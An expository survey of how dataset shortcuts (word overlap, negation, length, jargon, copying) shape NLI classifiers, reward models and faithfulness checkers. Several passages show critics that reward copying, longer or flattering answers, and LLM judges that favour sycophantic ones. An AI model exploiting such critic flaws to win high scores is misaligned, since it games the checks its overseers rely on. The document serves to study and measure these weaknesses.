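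A partial-input baseline can also expose faulty labels. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines benchmarks in which a model has to find the step where an AI agent's attempt at a task went wrong. Its baselines use only each step's position. On one benchmark, replaying the attempts could confirm a decisive step in only 11.1% of failures. Where such steps are rare, the labelled step is almost always the one where the agent gave up, so a rule that always picks the last step is almost always right. On the confirmed failures, position was almost no help in finding the decisive step.

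### Retraining without an input, and deleting it afterwards

All of these baselines are new models trained on reduced data, so they test the dataset. Someone with a trained critic can test the critic itself by deleting part of its input and seeing how the scores change.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, did both with reward models, which are critics trained on pairs of answers to predict which one is preferable. The answers responded to questions about images, so judging them properly usually requires the image. The table gives the percentage accuracy on held-out pairs from each of three datasets, where guessing would score 50%.

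| Training input | Test input | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| image and text | image and text | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| text only | text only | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |
| image and text | text only | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |

Retraining without images lowered accuracy by an average of 1.2 points, which shows that text alone is enough to predict the preferences in these datasets. Removing the images from a reward model already trained with them lowered accuracy by 2.8 points, so the trained critics relied little on them either. The preference for longer answers explains little of this, because text-only accuracy fell only slightly on test pairs that Li and colleagues had balanced for length. In POVID, the rejected answers are good answers with false details inserted, and the models seem to have learned to recognize inserted detail.

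The reliance on text made the models less accurate on unfamiliar data. When Li and colleagues tested each normally trained reward model on the other two datasets, average accuracy fell from 91.4% to 68.1%. On these unfamiliar pairs, the normal models were on average 39.5 percentage points less accurate when a text-only model got the pair wrong than when it got the pair right. Some of that gap may come from pairs that are hard for any model, but it is large enough to suggest that the models with images were making the same mistakes as the models without them.

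Deleting part of the input is harder to interpret when the remaining text reveals what is missing. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied reward models that estimate whether a solution to a math problem is correct. They had a language model write several solutions to each problem and kept the one with the highest score. They repeated this after deleting the problem from the reward model's input, and again after replacing it with a different problem. The figures are average percentages of problems solved over four test sets.

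| Reward model | No selection | Normal input | Problem deleted | Wrong problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, best of 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, best of 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |

Deleting the problem reduced the Skywork model's gain from selection by only 0.4 points, but the full gain was only 2.1 points. On two of the four test sets, selecting by the scores without the problem even gave slightly better solutions. The Llama-based model is more informative because its gain from selection was much larger. About 70% of that gain remained without the problem, and none remained when the model was given the wrong problem.

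Xu and colleagues also found that changing the numbers in a problem altered the reward model's scores more than deleting the problem did. If the model ignored the problem, its scores would not show this difference, so it evidently compares the problem with the solution when it has both. When the problem is missing, the model can probably reconstruct much of it from the solution, which tends to repeat the given quantities. Many arithmetic errors are also visible without the problem. A small change in scores after deletion therefore shows only that a critic can do without the input on those examples, not that it ignores the input.

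Deleting the premise can also make a classifier seem to rely on it more than it does. A classifier that has never seen an empty premise may score it erratically, so a large change in score could reflect the unfamiliar format more than the lost information. Retraining on partial inputs avoids this problem, but it produces a different model from the critic the developer wanted to evaluate.

### Why a low score does not clear a dataset

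A partial-input baseline can detect only cues that lie wholly within the part it sees. Feng and colleagues demonstrate this with a modified SNLI in which they add one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. The pair of code words determines the label:

| Premise code word | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
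| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word occurs with all three labels, so it is useless by itself. In the extreme version, where the examples contain only code words, neither a hypothesis-only nor a premise-only model can beat chance, but a model given both can be right every time without understanding anything.

They also found a natural case. A hypothesis-only BERT got 70.1% on SNLI, and adding just the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%. With the extra word, the model correctly labelled 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model got wrong. In one of them, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added word is "camera". The training data contain several premises in which children smile at a camera, paired with hypotheses in which a child is crying, all labelled as contradictions. This is arguably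 partly knowledge about the world, since children often do smile for cameras, but the word "camera" alone is a poor reason to conclude that nobody is crying.

For critics, the most important cue of this kind is copying. A summary-only baseline can't detect copying without the source, so it would miss both the word overlap that McCoy and colleagues exploited and the long copied passages associated with high FactCC scores. A developer could run every hypothesis-only test on a critic's training data, find nothing, and still end up with a critic that rewards copying.

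The same gap affects datasets built with these baselines. Feng and colleagues describe SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset whose developers selected wrong answers that would fool a set of partial-input and other simple classifiers. BERT, given the full input, then solved it easily. This filtering had removed only the patterns that those classifiers could detect.

### Why a high score does not prove that a classifier uses the cue

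A hypothesis-only model has only cues to rely on, but a model that also sees the premise may learn to use it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which studies language models that judge agents' failures, also distinguishes between whether a cue exists and whether a model uses it.

In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022), Srikanth and Rudinger took examples that a partial-input baseline had labelled correctly and edited the premise or other context so that a different label became correct. They left the text containing the cue unchanged, so a model that depended only on the cue would have kept its original prediction. Models trained on the full input often changed their predictions to match the new context, even where the cue was strong.

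A model given both texts can also score about the same as a hypothesis-only model without relying on the same cues. On the hardest part of ANLI, Saxon and colleagues got 48.1% with a hypothesis-only model and 49.8% with one given both texts. They estimated that both models were right on only about 27% of the examples, close to the 24% expected if their successes were unrelated.

The results on FEVER are less reassuring. Schuster and colleagues took 239 claims with their evidence and, for each, wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence that stated a contrary fact. For the claim that Tim Roth is an English actor, they wrote that he is an American actor and changed the evidence to match. Pairing each claim with each piece of evidence gives four pairs. Each claim is supported once and refuted once, so a claim-only model must score exactly 50%. Three classifiers that used evidence scored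 between 81% and 86% on FEVER's own supported and refuted claims, but only between 56% and 59% on the new pairs.

Two people who labelled a sample of the pairs agreed with 94% of the labels, so mistakes in the labels can't explain the drop. But give-away phrases may not explain all of it either. Much of the new evidence is false in the real world, and a classifier that relied on facts about Tim Roth from its training would fail in the same way. In both cases, a critic's score would depend too little on the source.

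## When a classifier learns the cue, and how strongly

Training pushes a classifier that sees the whole input towards using the cues in its data, because an imperfect classifier makes fewer mistakes if it uses them on data with the same cues as the training set.

### Why using the cue is correct on the training data

The word in the PMI example occurred in 2,700 of 100,000 contradictions and in 150 of 100,000 entailments, so it is 18 times as frequent in contradictions. Leaving neutral pairs aside, Bayes' rule turns this into a factor in the odds:

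odds of contradiction = 18 × odds of contradiction from the rest of the input

A naive Bayes classifier treats every word this way because it assumes that words occur independently within each class. It labels a sentence with this word an entailment only if the rest of the input favours entailment by more than 18 to 1. If the rest favours entailment by only 6 to 1, the odds are 18 to 6, or 3 to 1, for contradiction, and the probability of entailment is 25%. If the independence assumption holds, this is correct for the training data, where three quarters of the pairs with this evidence are contradictions.

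Now suppose someone uses the classifier on text in which the word is equally common under both labels. The correct probability of entailment is then 6 in 7, or 86%, but the classifier still returns 25%. Negation words may well shift like this, since *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that they are associated with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text produced under more natural conditions. The classifier would then give too low a score to a faithful summary sentence such as "The drug did not reduce mortality".

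The damage depends on how well the classifier can do the real task. If comparing the two texts gave odds of 1,000 to 1 for entailment, the cue's factor of 18 would reduce the odds to about 56 to 1, and the score would hardly change. Cues decide the outcome when the classifier is otherwise unsure, which probably happens more often with long or technical sources than with photo captions.

Cues can also favor the wrong label on new data. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, trained a hypothesis-only model on MultiNLI and tested it on JOCI, whose hypotheses were generated automatically instead of written by crowd workers. The model did slightly worse than guessing. DIIN, a neural network that reads both premise and hypothesis, got 41.2% on JOCI after ordinary training on MultiNLI. When the researchers retrained it with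 less weight on pairs whose label was easy to predict from the hypothesis alone, its accuracy rose to 48.6% on JOCI but fell from 76.2% to 66.7% on MultiNLI.

### Whether every informative word is a cue

The definition of a cue used so far requires a judgement about whether a feature makes the label true. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to avoid that judgement. It calls a task a *competency problem* if no single feature by itself gives any information about the label, and argues that tasks requiring language understanding are competency problems. Any word that predicts the label by itself then counts as an artifact. This includes even "amazing" in a film review, because a competent reader knows that the word can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence and judges the whole sentence.

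They model annotators' habits as selective rejection. A person draws examples from an unbiased pool in which a word goes equally often with two labels, and discards those that combine the word with the second label with probability r. The share of the word's remaining examples that carry the first label is

p = 1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0.5, this share is two thirds. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't change the share and only makes the imbalance easier to detect. Recruiting more annotators helps if their habits differ, but not if they all picked up the habit from the same instructions.

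To find such words, Gardner and colleagues use a standard test of whether a proportion differs from what chance would give:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected without bias (one third for SNLI). The invented words below show how this differs from PMI.

| Occurrences | Share with one label | PMI | z |
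|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 90% | 0.99 | 65.8 |
| 30 | 90% | 0.99 | 6.6 |
| 30,000 | 36% | 0.08 | 9.8 |

The third word has a very low PMI, yet the evidence of bias is stronger for it than for the second. The threshold is a z of about 5 after correcting for the 28,000 different words tested, so all three would pass. In SNLI, the words with the highest z for the neutral label are "for" and "to", which fits the workers' habit of adding a purpose.

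Classifiers seem to learn these weaker cues too. Gardner and colleagues gave single words alone as input to an ALBERT model (a smaller relative of BERT) trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The label's average probability was higher for the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For a RoBERTa model trained on RTE, an NLI dataset about a hundredth of SNLI's size, the difference for entailment was only 2.2 points. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are very unnatural, and the results may not show how a classifier treats the same words in a sentence.

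The main objection to this definition is that it is far too broad. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) considers the sentence "The pizza was amazing" in a dataset whose reviewers like pizza, so both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive label. Changing "pizza" to "movie" does not change the label, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. Only the correlation between "pizza" and the label is spurious in the causal sense. It is also more likely to fail in other data, because reviewers who dislike pizza are easier to imagine than reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult.

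Eisenstein also shows that a word can matter without being informative by itself. Suppose half of the positive reviews read "was delicious" and half "wasn't disappointing", while the negative ones are split evenly between "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious". No single word predicts the label, yet changing almost any of them would reverse it. Such perfect balance is very rare in real text, so nearly every word is informative to some degree. He concludes that identifying the dangerous correlations requires knowledge of the task.

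Negation in NLI is an awkward case for both views because it is a cue and also part of the meaning. Deleting "not" from a hypothesis usually changes the correct label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that features like this, which the label depends on, are more common in language tasks than irrelevant ones like "pizza". A critic that ignored negation would miss real contradictions, so it should interpret "not" together with the source.

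The statistical test is still a good way to list candidate cues, because nobody has to think of them beforehand. The strict standard also makes more sense for a critic than for a program that sorts film reviews, because reviewers who write "amazing" usually mean it, while a generator can add the word to any text.

### What favours a cue in training

Even a strong correlation between a cue and a label may have little effect on the classifier. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) measured both the correlation and the effect for the same cues. They had a language model propose patterns in MultiNLI as short programs, which they could run on every pair, and kept ten that correlated reliably with a label. They then had GPT-4o rewrite pairs to remove each pattern while keeping the correct label, and recorded how far a trained classifier's probability for the associated label fell.

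In the table, the odds ratio is the odds of the label with the pattern divided by the odds without it. Coverage is the percentage of that label's pairs that contain the pattern. The fall is for BERT, in percentage points. The last column lists the classifiers with a confirmed effect.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Coverage | Fall | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.5 | 88.5 | 15.0 | both |
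| Over half of the shorter text's words shared | entailment | 3.2 | 38.7 | 13.2 | both |
| Over 40% of all distinct words shared | entailment | 3.1 | 26.2 | 11.4 | both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 3.3 | 9.1 | 11.1 | both |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "nothing" | contradiction | 8.1 | 1.6 | 10.1 | BERT |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in one text only | contradiction | 5.6 | 6.4 | 8.6 | both |
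| Negation in hypothesis | contradiction | 2.9 | 31.6 | 7.9 | both |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise; "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | contradiction | 10.0 | 1.0 | 7.4 | neither |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise; "no" or "none" in hypothesis | contradiction | 5.4 | 4.2 | 6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise; "never" or "always" in hypothesis | contradiction | 3.4 | 2.0 | 6.7 | BERT |

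A pattern's frequency seems to matter more than its strength. The fall has a rank correlation of 0.72 with coverage and −0.30 with the odds ratio. We would expect this from training that lowers the average error, because a pattern found in 1% of the pairs has little influence on the average. But there are only ten patterns, and three of them measure word overlap in different ways. When a pair contained several patterns, the rewriting removed them together, so the figures probably overstate each pattern's effect.

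The pattern with the highest odds ratio is also the rarest. Ravuru and Srivastava take its nonsignificant result as a sign that the classifiers don't use it, but they had only 27 usable pairs. They estimate that a test of that size had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect as large as the one they observed, so it remains unclear whether the classifiers use the pattern.

Their results for sentiment classifiers look like a clearer case of strong correlation without reliance, at least for individual words. On two sets of film reviews, words such as "superb" and "terrible" had average odds ratios of about 5, but removing them changed BERT's probabilities by less than one point on average. BERT evidently doesn't depend on those particular words, but it might still depend on similar ones, because the rewritten reviews had to stay as positive or negative as before, and that usually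 requires another word of praise or blame.

A cue also has more influence when few training examples contradict it. Fewer than one in a thousand MultiNLI training pairs are exceptions to McCoy and colleagues' rule that full word overlap means entailment. Korakakis and Vlachos (2023), in *Improving the robustness of NLI models with minimax training*, tracked a classifier's errors during training. Entailed pairs with high overlap mostly had low error. The pairs with high error were largely non-entailed pairs with high overlap, so the classifier had fitted the rule but was still getting the exceptions wrong.

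They also planted a cue, which let them vary its reliability alone. They put a label at the start of every training hypothesis. It was the correct label with probability p and a random one otherwise. In the test data, the planted label was always random. BERT's test accuracy fell rapidly as p increased, although the rest of each pair still contained everything needed to answer correctly.

Training sets also tend to favor simple rules because they rarely contain two nearly identical inputs with different labels, such as an example and a copy with a small change that reverses its meaning. Gardner and colleagues point out that a rule that ignores such changes can therefore fit the data perfectly, and a learning method that prefers simple rules will tend to find it. This argument is theoretical and depends on neural networks having that preference, but it explains why a popular remedy is to add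 copies of examples with small edits that change the label.

### Easy and hard test examples

In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues published the first widely used evidence that full-input classifiers rely on cues. They used their hypothesis-only model to divide the SNLI and MultiNLI test sets into an easy subset, which it labelled correctly, and a hard subset, which it did not. They tested three of the best NLI models of the time on these subsets, all trained on both the premise and the hypothesis. The MultiNLI figures are for the genres that also occur in its training data.

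| Model | SNLI easy (%) | SNLI hard (%) | MultiNLI easy (%) | MultiNLI hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 92.4 | 69.4 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 92.6 | 71.3 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 93.4 | 72.7 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on artifacts, but a model that gets 72.7% on the hard subset must also be making considerable use of the premise, because the hypothesis-only model scores zero there by construction. Some of the gap may have nothing to do with shortcuts, since hard examples can be difficult for other reasons and some are mislabelled. For instance, the hypothesis about the man with no chest hair contains a cue for contradiction but is labelled entailment, so a cue-based model would get it "wrong" and it would count as hard.

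The reweighting experiment of Zhang and colleagues helps separate these explanations because it changes how useful the cues are without changing the test examples. With ordinary training on SNLI, DIIN scored 93.5% on their easy subset and 73.8% on the hard one. With reweighting, it scored 80.7% and 75.4%. The gap shrank from about 20 points to 5, mostly because accuracy on the easy examples fell. This suggests that DIIN had got many of the easy examples right because of their cues, although reweighting also reduces the amount of useful training data, which could itself lower accuracy.

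Later classifiers do better on the hard examples. Korakakis and Vlachos found that BERT-base, the smaller of the two original BERT models, scored 81.1% on SNLI's hard subset, a clear improvement on DIIN. Results on this subset do not show which cue caused the remaining errors.

### Word overlap and the HANS test

HANS, the test set that McCoy and colleagues built in 2019 to expose the overlap rule, isolates a single cue. It has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) counted both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment when it used HANS to test a classifier based on the language model Llama 2.

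Models from 2019 mostly failed on the HANS pairs where the overlap rule gives the wrong answer. Korakakis and Vlachos tested newer, larger models on all of HANS and on two tests of other shortcuts, Symmetric and PAWS. Symmetric is a set of FEVER claims and evidence that Schuster and colleagues rewrote, and a claim-only model gets 50% on it. PAWS tests whether a classifier trained to recognise paraphrased questions will accept two questions just because they share most of their words.

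| Model | HANS (%) | Symmetric (%) | PAWS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 62.6 | 55.1 | 36.0 |
| BERT-large | 71.6 | 60.1 | 38.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 74.9 | 67.6 | 38.8 |
| XLNet-large | 76.1 | 68.5 | 44.7 |

A larger version of the same model and models with improved pretraining do better on all three tests, but the gains are uneven. The best of the four models was still wrong more than half the time on PAWS. BERT-base scored 90.8% on held-out question pairs from the dataset it was trained on, so the usual evaluation would not have revealed its failure on PAWS.

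Pretraining can matter more than size. Ravuru and Srivastava got 52.4% on HANS with BERT-base and 74.5% with RoBERTa-base, which has a similar design but learned from much more text. RoBERTa-base did about as well as the much larger RoBERTa-large did in Korakakis and Vlachos's tests. RoBERTa also showed no reliable effect for three of the contradiction patterns that BERT used. One likely reason is that a model that already represents grammar well can learn the intended task from fewer examples, so the cue helps it less.

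HANS scores also vary considerably with training details. The two studies' scores for BERT-base differ by 10 points, so small differences between models from separate studies mean little.

Better pretraining does not help with every cue. Ravuru and Srivastava also trained BERT and RoBERTa to detect toxic comments, using a dataset in which mentions of some religious, racial and other groups are correlated with the toxic label. They measured accuracy separately for toxic and non-toxic comments about each group. The lowest accuracy was 59.0% for BERT and 55.7% for RoBERTa. Better knowledge of grammar helps a model identify who paid whom in the HANS example of the actor and the judge, but it doesn't reveal that comments mentioning a religion are toxic more often in this dataset than elsewhere.

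Ravuru and Srivastava published their scores in 2026, but BERT and RoBERTa date from 2018 and 2019, so their results don't show how language models of 2025 and 2026 would do on HANS. A high score from a recent model would be hard to interpret anyway, because the test has been public since 2019 and could be in the training data. The older models are still relevant to text critics because people still use small classifiers of this type for scoring, as Williams did in 2026 with clinical summaries.

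The overlap cue persists in newer data. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, tests a rule that uses only the amount of overlap, predicting entailment when it is high, contradiction when it is medium and neutral when it is low. The rule's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 54.1% on the normal test set, compared with 57.0% before filtering designed to reduce the cue. On a harder subset it was 39.7%. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) reports the corresponding error in a classifier used as a checker, which gave high entailment scores to some meaningless sentences that shared words with their source. The paper gives only individual examples, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

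### From preference data to preference models

Many current critics are reward models, which learn from people's choices between two answers instead of from NLI labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct recent attempt to trace cues from such data into the critics. It studies five features: length, structure (such as bulleted lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and vagueness.

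To isolate a feature, they had GPT-4o write an answer and then rewrite it with more of the feature. A rewrite may also change other things, such as fluency, so they had GPT-4o rewrite the result to remove the feature, and then compared the two rewrites. They made 100 such pairs per feature and had three people judge each pair.

They tested four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data, and three general language models used as judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their main measure, the *skew*, is the percentage of pairs in which a critic prefers the version with more of the feature. The ideal is the skew of the human judges, which need not be 50%.

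The reward models preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. They preferred the answer with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. The reward models also preferred the vaguer answer about 61% of the time. They chose the more structured answer in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people did. The reward models were also close to people on sycophancy, but the general language models preferred the sycophantic answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people, so size and extensive pretraining evidently hadn't prevented this bias.

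Across all features, the critics disagreed with the majority of the human judges on 39.4% of pairs. That figure somewhat overstates the critics' errors, because the judges often disagreed with one another. The agreement rates that Bharadwaj and colleagues report imply that all three judges agreed on only about one in six of the length pairs that had a clear majority. The gap between the two skews is better evidence of bias, although with 100 pairs, each percentage has a margin of error of up to 10 points.

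In 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data, examined to find the source of the biases, people chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured. They chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it. Both features were therefore available as cues, and structure, which had the larger imbalance in the data, also had the larger skew in the reward models.

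The comparison changes if bias means departure from human judgement. Structure had the larger imbalance in the data, but the reward models agreed with people about it. Jargon was nearly balanced, yet the reward models preferred it far more often than people did. Length fits even less well with the idea that larger imbalances lead to larger biases. Its correlation with human choices was about the same in the training data as in the rewritten pairs. In those pairs, people tended to prefer the shorter answer, but the reward models preferred the longer one. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test the idea across all five features, and five would be too few to settle it. Their results show that some of the cues are present in the data and that the critics have biases, but not that the size of an imbalance predicts the size of a bias.

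They suggest that reward models amplify small imbalances in the data. Some apparent amplification would occur in any case because of how reward models work. A reward model gives each answer a score s, and training fits the scores to this formula for the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2:

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

If nothing else mattered, a 65.5% preference for structure would correspond to a score advantage of 0.64, and a 54.4% preference for jargon to an advantage of 0.18. But the skew records only which answer scores higher, so if two answers were otherwise equal, either advantage would make the one with the feature win every time, for a skew of 100%. A critic that has accurately learned a small preference can therefore show a high skew on such pairs. To tell whether a critic has exaggerated a cue, we would have to compare the size of the score difference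 with the imbalance in the data.

A preference cue can also change direction from one dataset to another, as with the NLI cues that misled classifiers on JOCI. Ravuru and Srivastava applied the first stages of their method to RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. In one of its six parts, length and formatting mostly indicated the rejected answer, whereas people had favoured structured answers in the Skywork data. A reward model that had learned from Skywork to favour structure would be at a disadvantage on that part.

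## How shortcut-reliant critics err on machine-written text

A critic can misjudge machine-written text even if the generator never sees its scores, because that text differs from the examples the classifier learned from.

### What changes when a classifier becomes a critic

Premises are often longer when a classifier is reused as a critic. SNLI's premises are single captions, while the articles in one common test set for critics average 33 sentences. An article that long contains most of the words in almost any summary of it, so a classifier that treats shared words as a sign of entailment will tend to accept unfaithful summaries as well as faithful ones.

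Generators also make different mistakes from crowd workers. Workers who needed a false sentence usually negated the caption or named an incompatible activity. Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) found in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* that summarisation models often join a subject and an object from different parts of a long sentence. In one example, the source says that Prince George may soon be an older brother because the duchess is due to give birth, and the summary says that Prince George is giving birth. The summary sentence uses only words from the source, in the same order, and contains no negation. Hypotheses like that in SNLI or MultiNLI are usually entailments, so the cues favour entailment even though the summary is false.

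Finally, people often use a critic's scores to rank texts instead of labelling them, and ranking is more sensitive to small changes in score. In the earlier example, a negation word cuts the odds of entailment from 1,000 to 1 to about 56 to 1. The probability falls only from 0.999 to 0.982, so the label stays the same, but the drop is enough to rank a faithful sentence below an unfaithful one that scores 0.99.

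### Re-ranking summaries with NLI classifiers

Falke and colleagues tested whether NLI classifiers could pick out a correct summary from several candidates. They scored each candidate with the formula given earlier, which takes the highest entailment probability each summary sentence gets from any source sentence and averages these values. For 200 news articles, they took five candidates from one summarisation system and had crowd workers check them. Of these articles, 107 had both correct and incorrect candidates, so a perfect critic could have ranked a correct one first for all 107.

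They also ran a simpler test with 373 pairs of summary sentences. Each pair had one correct and one incorrect sentence, both based on the same source sentence. The table shows each classifier's error rate on both tests and its accuracy on NLI.

| Classifier | NLI training data | NLI accuracy (%) | Incorrect summary ranked first (%) | Incorrect sentence preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | SNLI | 86.4 | 51.4 | 42.6 |
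| ESIM | SNLI | 88.5 | 39.3 | 32.4 |
| InferSent | MultiNLI | 70.3 | 38.3 | 41.3 |
| SSE | MultiNLI | 73.7 | 45.8 | 37.3 |
| BERT | MultiNLI | 83.6 | 28.0 | 35.9 |

The generator's own first choice was incorrect for 42.1% of the articles, and re-ranking with DA or SSE increased that rate. Re-ranking with BERT reduced it considerably but still left more than half of the errors. Among the other classifiers, NLI accuracy predicted re-ranking performance poorly. SSE beat InferSent on MultiNLI and on the sentence pairs but did worse at re-ranking whole summaries, though with 107 articles a difference of a few points could be due to chance.

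ESIM's small gain disappeared on new articles. Falke and colleagues used it to choose among 100 candidate summaries for each of 100 test articles, and the share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%. ESIM replaced an incorrect summary with a correct one 11 times and did the reverse 14 times. These counts are too small to show that re-ranking did harm, but they are no evidence that it helped. Choosing among 100 candidates instead of five may have hurt, because a larger set is more likely to include an incorrect summary that the classifier badly overrates. Falke and colleagues did not have the fine-tuned BERT model available for this test.

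According to one source sentence, a home built for a former Australian prime minister had opened for inspection a day after his death. All five classifiers gave an entailment probability of at least 96% to the incorrect summary "the home was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing". Falke and colleagues suggest that word overlap explains such scores, and that the move from captions and MultiNLI's genres to news may also matter. Overlap can't be the whole explanation, because InferSent gave only 34% to the correct alternative, which also uses only words from the source.

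Crowd workers chose the incorrect sentence in 16.1% of the pairs, half the error rate of ESIM, the best of the five classifiers on this test. Newer classifiers do much better, as the RoBERTa results given earlier for similar pairs show.

### Splitting documents into sentences

In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) argue that earlier attempts to check summaries with NLI classifiers failed because the classifiers learn from pairs of sentences but then have to judge whole documents. In their main example, a classifier gave a probability of 0.91 that an article entailed a three-sentence summary, although the last sentence was unsupported. When they compared every article sentence with every summary sentence, the highest scores for the three summary sentences were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, and the low third score revealed the error.

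They tested the idea on six collections of human-checked news summaries. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on consistent summaries and the accuracy on inconsistent ones. Guessing scores 50%. The figures below are for the simpler of their two methods, which applies Falke and colleagues' formula to text units of various sizes. For training, they added a newer dataset, VitaminC, to MultiNLI.

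| Source unit | Summary unit | Trained on MultiNLI (%) | Trained on MultiNLI and VitaminC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document | Whole summary | 56.4 | 72.1 |
| Whole document | Sentence | 57.4 | 73.1 |
| Paragraph | Sentence | 65.2 | 72.6 |
| Two sentences | Sentence | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| Sentence | Sentence | 70.3 | 72.1 |

Splitting the text raised the MultiNLI classifier's accuracy by about 14 points but made almost no difference once VitaminC was in the training data. The mismatch therefore seems to depend on the classifier's training data and isn't a general limit of NLI classifiers. It also can't explain the failures that Falke and colleagues found, because their formula already compared single sentences. The weaker classifiers of the time are a more likely cause. Laban and colleagues got only 56.9% with DA.

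The second method, SummaC-Conv, reached 74.4%, compared with 69.4% for the best earlier critic. For each summary sentence, it counts how many of the source sentences' scores fall into each of 50 ranges. It then combines the counts into one score, using weights learned from 10,000 of FactCC's automatically generated examples. It therefore depends less on any single extreme score, which may be a classifier error.

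The choice of NLI dataset also mattered. With a large BERT-type model, SummaC-Conv scored 62.4% after training on SNLI and 73.0% after training on MultiNLI. Laban and colleagues attribute the gap to SNLI's photo captions, which are unlike news. But SNLI also has much stronger hypothesis-only cues than MultiNLI, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

Even the improved critics did poorly on summaries that copy little from the article. On summaries from models trained on XSum, the simpler method scored 58.4% and SummaC-Conv 66.4%. A program that only checked whether the names in a summary also occurred in the article scored 63.3%. FactCC scored 75.9% on its own test set but only 57.6% on the XSum summaries.

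### Copying as a substitute for faithfulness

Durmus and colleagues asked whether critics measure faithfulness or mainly copying. They measured copying by *coverage*, the percentage of a summary's words that also appear in the article, and by *density*. A summary that shuffles the article's words has high coverage but low density. The critics were FactCC and DAE, a model by Goyal and Durrett that checks whether the source supports each grammatical link between words in the summary. The summaries came from 16 systems, and people had already rated their faithfulness.

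| Measure | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation with density |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| DAE | 0.38 | 0.76 |

Both critics' scores correlated more strongly with density, a simple measure of copying, than with the human ratings. Density agreed with the ratings about as well as DAE did and significantly better than FactCC did, so it could have replaced either critic on these summaries without any loss.

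Developers often use critics to decide which of two systems is more faithful, so Durmus and colleagues also checked how often each measure ranked pairs of systems in the same order as people did. They repeated this for systems that were both *abstractive*, meaning that they mostly rephrase the source (density below 30), and faithful (average human rating above 4.5 out of 5).

| Measure | All pairs of systems (%) | Pairs of abstractive, faithful systems (%) |
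|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 56.5 | 26.6 |
| Density | 81.0 | 40.5 |
| FactCC | 78.9 | 38.3 |
| DAE | 80.4 | 37.9 |

The full set includes a system that copies an article's first three sentences and others that rephrase heavily. Systems that copy whole sentences rarely invent anything, so a critic can order many pairs of systems correctly by checking which one copies more. Within the abstractive, faithful group, all the systems copy little, so checking for copying no longer works. A critic that compared the summary's meaning with the source's should still have had some success, but FactCC and DAE failed along with density. This group also matters most to developers because it includes the best summarisation systems.

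All four measures fell below 50% accuracy on this group. Any critic would normally lose some accuracy here because the human ratings are close together, but random errors would only bring it down to about 50%. Perhaps the systems that copied slightly more were rated slightly less faithful, in which case a critic that followed copying would be wrong more often than right. With so few systems in the group, the result could also be due to chance. The pairs were not impossible to order, since a version of FactCC trained to ignore density got 59.2% of them right.

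These results meet the first condition of the test that Durmus and colleagues proposed, because the critics agree with people on the usual data but not on data where copying doesn't help. There is only indirect evidence for the second condition, that the critics' scores still correlate with density on the data where copying doesn't help.

### Why the correlation is not proof

The scores of a critic that judged faithfulness perfectly would also correlate with density, because summaries that copy more tend to be more faithful. Falke and colleagues found errors in 8% of summaries from a system that copied heavily, compared with 25% and 26% for two that rephrased more.

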